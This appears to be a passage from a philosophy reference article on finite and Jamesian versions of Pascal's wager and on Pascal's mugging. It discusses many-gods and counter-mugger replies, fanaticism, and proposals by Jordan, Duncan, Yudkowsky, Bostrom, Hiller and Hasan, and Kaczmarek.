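He may have conceded too much. If the reward is a million units and the earlier values still hold (200 units for unbelief and 100 for mistaken belief), an atheist who gives God one chance in a thousand should value belief at about 1,100 units, far more than 200. At one chance in a hundred thousand, belief is worth about 110 units and she should remain an atheist. The wager fails only for the firmest atheists, and how many depends on how large a reward its defender claims.

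Duncan prefers to leave the size of the reward open. He calls it *H* and stipulates that *H* is large enough to outweigh any worldly consideration. Hájek had objected that any finite reward could have been greater, so God would be settling for less than the best, and that rival sects could start outbidding one another. Duncan replies that *H* only represents the idea that salvation is incomparably good and does not measure it. If *p* is the probability of the Christian-favouring god and *f* is the net worldly advantage of unbelief, Christianity is the better bet when

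*p* − *s* > *f* ÷ *H*.

Since *H* is enormous, the right-hand side is almost zero, and Christianity wins if *p* is greater than *s*. The tie-break rule gave the same condition, so a finite reward does not answer Duncan's modest objection.

Mougin and Sober had already made a similar point against finite wagers. Jordan replied that the wager survives if theism promises far more than its rivals, or if the theology that rewards atheists has zero probability. In a note he suggested that a wagerer might expect little from such a theology because an agent who hands out rewards contrary to our ordinary sense of fairness is not trustworthy. Duncan's example of the teacher with the candy raises the same difficulty for a god who saves only Christians.

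### The Jamesian wager

In 2006, Jordan took an argument from James that he considers stronger than Pascal's. He calls it the Jamesian wager, after James's essay "The Will to Believe". It applies only when the evidence for and against God is roughly balanced, and it uses the benefits of belief in this life to break a tie about the next. In *Religion and Secular Utility* (2013), Duncan sets out the tie as follows.

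| | Traditional god | Sceptic-favouring god | No god |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | ∞ | −∞ | believer's happiness in this life |
| Do not believe | −∞ | ∞ | unbeliever's happiness in this life |

Expected utility gives no answer here, because both rows come to infinity minus infinity. Jordan instead proposes the Next Best Thing rule, under which one should choose an option if its best outcome is at least as good as the best outcome of every alternative, its worst outcome is at least as good as their worst, and it does better in all the remaining cases. The two rows have the same best and worst outcomes, so the choice depends on the last column, where there is no god. Pascal's matrix gave unbelief the advantage there, but Jordan argues that believers are happier even if there is no god.

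His evidence comes from social science, including a large 2001 review by Harold Koenig and colleagues. They found that 80 per cent of studies on religion and happiness reported at least one significant positive correlation. People who attended services at least weekly had a mortality rate 25 to 33 per cent lower during follow-up periods of 5 to 28 years. Duncan notes a book-length critique by Sloan, who complained that researchers neglected other possible causes and sometimes changed their hypotheses to fit the data. In his 2008 essay, Jordan responds to the worry that correlation doesn't establish causation. He says it is prudent to act as if religion produces the benefits, since doing so has few drawbacks. But this assumes that a religious life has few drawbacks, which is part of what the studies were supposed to show.

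The rule is easy to defeat, because it gives no verdict once we add a possible god who gives sceptics an extra thousand happy years and believers nothing. Unbelief does better if that god exists, so belief no longer does better in all the remaining cases. Jordan could assign this god a probability of zero. But if he may do that, he may also assign zero to the earlier sceptic-favouring god who created the tie, and then there would be no tie to break.

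Duncan's main objection is that happiness is worth less when it rests on a false belief. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a man who takes pleasure in his friends without knowing that they ridicule him behind his back. If the man would be better off with real friends, then his happiness is worth less than it feels. Jordan claims only that believers come out at least slightly ahead, so a small discount for false belief could reverse the result. Suppose a believer has 210 units of happiness, 60 of them from her religion, and an unbeliever has 200. If there is no god, a discount of 20 per cent on those 60 units leaves the believer with 198. Jordan could not distinguish the two cases by replying that the believer doesn't know her belief is false, because the man in Nagel's example doesn't know he is mistaken either.

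The Canadian philosopher John Schellenberg debated the argument with Jordan in 2008. His first complaint, in *Jordan's Jamesian Wager* (2008), is that the studies support religion in general rather than theism in particular. Buddhist meditation groups also offer community and hope, and the few studies of non-Western religions found similar benefits. Jordan compares the choice to that of a parent who must pick a medical treatment for a child and should prefer one with experimental support to one that few people have studied. This is sensible advice if the studies tested theism separately, but studies of religious life in general give little reason to prefer one religion to another.

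Schellenberg also argues that people can have the benefits without believing. A person can assent to a religious claim, picture the world as if the claim were true and live accordingly, while knowing that the evidence is balanced. He calls this faith, and thinks it better than belief because a person who sets out to believe when the evidence is balanced must deceive herself about it. He adds that even a convinced naturalist might find peace in giving full attention to this world.

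Jordan replies that theism offers more hope than naturalism, and that belief can develop without self-deception. A person can choose to accept a proposition and act as though it were true until belief follows. But even before she believes, she already has nearly everything Schellenberg means by faith. If she also has the community, the practices and the hope, Jordan still has to explain what she would gain in this life by coming to believe.

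## Pascal's mugging and the mugger who wants the opposite

Pascal's defenders can avoid the paradoxes of infinity by positing a very large finite reward, but anyone can promise such a reward. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger with no proof promises or threatens something so vast that even a tiny chance he is telling the truth seems to require paying him. One reply is to imagine a counter-mugger who would do the opposite of what the mugger promises, so that paying does as much harm as good. The counter-mugger offsets the mugger's offer as an invented god offsets the reward in Pascal's wager, and a rule that excludes one may exclude the other.

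### The threat and the offer

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

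Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that assigns a hypothesis a lower probability if it takes a longer computer program to describe. He explains in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts with a probability of about one in a million. But a short program can produce an enormous number, so the number of lives at stake can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. An AI that simply followed the calculation might therefore pay the stranger, when a person would just laugh.

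The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the threat into an offer. In the dialogue by Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal, or 1 Util. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that he will also keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is

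10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 Utils,

and Pascal hands over the wallet. He has doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that his powers are strictly finite.

Pascal may go wrong by naming a probability before he hears the promise. Earlier in the dialogue, when the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, Pascal replies that such a large repayment is much less likely than a small one. He doesn't insist on this once they start discussing magic, so the mugger can choose a reward large enough to outweigh whatever probability Pascal has named.

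Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue with a more careful Pascal, who says that the chance of receiving *x* days of bliss is one in 1,000,000(*x* + 1,000). No promise then has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then produces a boss, who claims that 2ˣ colleagues are silently making the same promise. The possible rewards now add up to a sum that grows without limit. Pascal can choose a probability that falls faster, but Hiller and Hasan think it ad hoc to change the formula each time the mugger improves his story.

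Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to cause trouble. He would give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having such powers, which makes the offer of 10¹⁸ days a poor one. He thinks the difficulty begins with numbers like a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

### How close the balance must be

Let *p* be the probability that paying brings the reward and *q* the probability that refusing brings the same reward, from a counter-mugger. If the reward is worth *V* and the wallet is worth *c*, paying is the better bet when

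*p* − *q* > *c* ÷ *V*.

This is Duncan's condition for the finite wager, with the counter-mugger in place of the sceptic-favouring god.

In Bostrom's case, the counter-mugger defeats the offer if he is at least 99 per cent as probable as the mugger, which is demanding but conceivable. Suppose instead that the stake is 10¹⁰⁰ units and the mugger has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If the counter-mugger's probability is smaller by one part in a million, the difference is 10⁻²⁶, and paying is still better by 10⁷⁴ units. For that advantage to shrink to one unit, the two probabilities would have to agree to within one part in 10⁸⁰, and 10⁸⁰ is, by Yudkowsky's figure, about the number of atoms in the known universe.

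If the counter-mugger is instead more probable by one part in a million, Pascal should keep his wallet, because refusing is better by about 10⁷⁴ units. But he would then be keeping it in the hope of a magical reward, and he ought to give up his house rather than let the stranger have ten livres. Ordinary reasons, such as wanting the money, can decide the matter only if the two sides balance almost exactly.

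In his post, Yudkowsky thinks the many possible gods, including a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven, easily dispose of the wager, because one can argue that infinite expected utilities cancel. (Strictly, they tie or leave the sum undefined, but the calculation gives no guidance either way.) For the mugging, however, he writes only that if the probabilities "did not exactly cancel out", the tiny differences between them would dominate the AI's decision. He doesn't argue there that they fail to cancel, though his way of assigning probabilities makes it likely. A program describing a being who rewards payment differs from one describing a being who rewards refusal, and if the shortest descriptions differ in length by a single bit, one hypothesis starts out about twice as probable as the other.

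A reader of Yudkowsky's post thought the opposite possibilities do cancel out. He wrote that typing QWERTYUIOP might cause near-infinite suffering somewhere, but nobody avoids typing it, since it could just as easily save lives. Another reader answered that the mugger's case is different because the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

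### The mugger's word as evidence

Hiller and Hasan give the fullest defence of the counter-mugger, in what they call a "many muggers" reply modelled on the many-gods objection. In their version, a stranger enters the alley and tells Pascal that if he declines the mugger's offer, someone else might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for declining. They argue that the mugger tricks Pascal into counting one remote possibility while leaving out its counterparts. Once Pascal notices that every such reward for paying is matched by one for refusing, he can ignore both sets.

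They don't claim that one may ignore small probabilities in general. A single car journey has a small chance of making climate change worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the driver should count the difference. Their reply therefore leaves expected utility theory unchanged, which is its main attraction.

They also deny that the mugger's promise supports paying him. A being who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would have little need for Pascal's wallet, so by Bayes' theorem the demand for it should lower Pascal's confidence that the mugger has such powers.

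This seems right about the powers, but the choice also depends on what the mugger would do if he had them. Suppose his demand lowers the probability that he has them from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²³. Suppose too that a being with such powers who made this promise would be 51 per cent likely to reward payment and 49 per cent likely to reward refusal. With a stake of 10¹⁰⁰ units, paying is still better by 2 × 10⁷⁵ units. Other beings in the alley don't offset this advantage unless they are more likely to reward refusal than payment, and there is no obvious reason why they should be. Hiller and Hasan's stranger concedes that if the two sets of possibilities were not equal in value, perhaps Pascal should accept.

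They do better to claim only that Pascal, from his position, has no reason to rank one set above the other. This falls short of the cancellation they want, because being unable to tell which of two quantities is larger doesn't make them equal. But the mugger says that Pascal is *required* to pay, and to show that, the mugger needs the difference to be in his own favour. Duncan's modest form of the many-gods objection works in the same way.

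### Leaving the mugger out

Other philosophers would drop the mugger from the calculation without bringing in a rival. Hájek and Jackson explain why this is tempting. A random person in a stadium might have the mugger's powers, so Pascal should offer her his wallet unasked. But she might also reward the gift with many days of misery. Once all such possibilities count, it is hard to see how the sum will turn out, and rounding their probabilities down to zero would be simpler.

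Rounding down conflicts with fanaticism, the view that for any finite good and any probability above zero, that probability of some larger finite good is better than the smaller good for certain. Most people find fanaticism absurd when they first meet it, but rejecting it has unwelcome consequences too. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features. It is reckless, and recommends giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of an enormous gain; it is timid, and allows someone to pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk; or it denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

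A series of trades illustrates the problem. It starts with a guaranteed prize, and each trade multiplies the prize by a billion but reduces the chance of winning it by one per cent of its current value. Each trade looks like an improvement. After 2,300 trades, the chance of winning is about one in eleven billion. Anyone who accepts every trade as an improvement, and thinks that a series of improvements must end in something better than it started with, must prefer this gamble to the guaranteed prize.

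Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless conclusion, and Hájek and Jackson report that Wilkinson finds its consequences easier to live with than those of rejecting it. The many-muggers reply avoids this dispute because it is compatible with fanaticism. For the same reason, it doesn't help against a mugger who has slightly better evidence than his rivals.

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, proposes a test that doesn't depend on probability alone. He compares the mugger with a warlord who asks for some pocket change and promises that, if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days, he will release medicine that would save millions of children. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, Kaczmarek would accept the warlord's and refuse the mugger's. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely but fits our understanding of how the world works, whereas magic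 from another dimension would force us to abandon that understanding. Kaczmarek calls a possibility outlandish if it could happen only on accounts of the world that a person scarcely believes, and he argues that one may ignore such possibilities however large the reward.

### Jordan's grounds in the alley

Hiller and Hasan cite Cargile and Ian Hacking as forerunners of their reply, but not Jordan. The mugging resembles Jordan's problem in structure, since counter-muggers block it as invented gods block the wager. A rule that excludes whatever is merely conceivable removes the obstacle in both cases. Pascal's defender welcomes that result in the wager, but in the mugging he might have to hand over his wallet, because the mugger has at least spoken, while the counter-mugger is only imagined.

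Which of the two the rule would exclude depends on the ground one takes from Jordan.

| Ground for a probability of zero | Mugger | Counter-mugger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No living tradition | excluded | excluded | keep the wallet |
| Too bizarre | excluded | excluded | keep the wallet |
| No evidence, where any testimony counts | remains | excluded | pay |
| No evidence, where only credible testimony counts | excluded | excluded | keep the wallet |

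The tradition test excludes both the mugger and the counter-mugger, but it would still exclude the mugger after he had proved himself. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger tears open the sky above the street, and his victim still refuses to believe that he can save a googolplex lives, because she began with a probability so close to zero that no experience could raise it far enough. The test also offers no protection against a mugger whose claims had been examined by generations of learned followers who paid him, since he would pass and the counter-mugger would not.

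Jordan's example of the coin that stays in mid-air suggests excluding a hypothesis because it is too bizarre. The closest parallel is Kaczmarek's test, which deals with both muggers but could also undermine Pascal's wager. Kaczmarek treats accounts of the world as having no exceptions, so someone can't defend the possibility of a miracle by calling it a rare event in an otherwise ordinary world. An unbeliever who gives very little credence to any account of the world that includes God could therefore ignore the reward of heaven as well. The wager would still address people who take theism fairly seriously, but it was supposed to work for any probability of God's existence above zero.

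The remaining consideration is evidence, and Jordan's 1998 wording assigns zero probability to any theology that no credible evidence supports. The result therefore depends on whether the mugger's word is credible. Hiller and Hasan's argument about the wallet is a good reason to say it isn't. Without such a reason, the rule excludes the counter-mugger and leaves nothing to offset the mugger's offer.

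Requiring options to be live does not help against Bostrom's mugger. The mugger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension, and believing in such a place would upset most of what Pascal thinks about the world. That belief is therefore dead for Pascal, but he can pay the mugger without believing him.

### What a finite stake changes

When the reward is infinite, any rival, however unlikely, can force a tie, but a tie is harder to force when the reward is finite. If the counter-mugger is half as probable as the mugger and offers the same amount, half of the mugger's advantage remains, which is still astronomical. This is why someone can think, as Yudkowsky does, that the many-gods objection defeats the wager but that the mugging remains unsolved.

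Jordan's finite wager is still vulnerable to invented gods, because their inventors can raise the promised reward. Suppose the sidewalk god has one chance in a trillion of existing and promises 10¹⁰⁰ units for avoiding the cracks. Avoiding them then has an expected value of 10⁸⁸ units, far more than any bet on a billion-unit heaven. This is a version of Pascal's mugging. Unless Jordan can explain why larger promises deserve lower probabilities, he again needs to give every invented god a probability of zero, which the finite wager had seemed to make unnecessary.

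Yudkowsky's later post discusses one such explanation, which he credits to the economist Robin Hanson. If a decision settles the fate of *X* people, few of them can be the one making it, so the chance of being in that position is roughly one in *X*. The mugger then gains nothing by naming a bigger number, and his offer deserves only as much weight as the evidence he presents. Yudkowsky finds the result odd but knows of no better proposal. But because the argument concerns one person's influence over many others, it doesn't obviously apply to Bostrom's mugger, or to a god who promises a single believer a vast number of happy days.

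Counter-muggers can raise their offers too. If every conceivable offer counts, and the rewards grow faster than the probabilities shrink, then, as Yudkowsky points out, the sum of the expected rewards doesn't converge. Paying and refusing would both have no defined expected utility, like bets on gods who punish each other's worshippers forever. Making every reward finite doesn't prevent this unless there is also an upper limit on the rewards.
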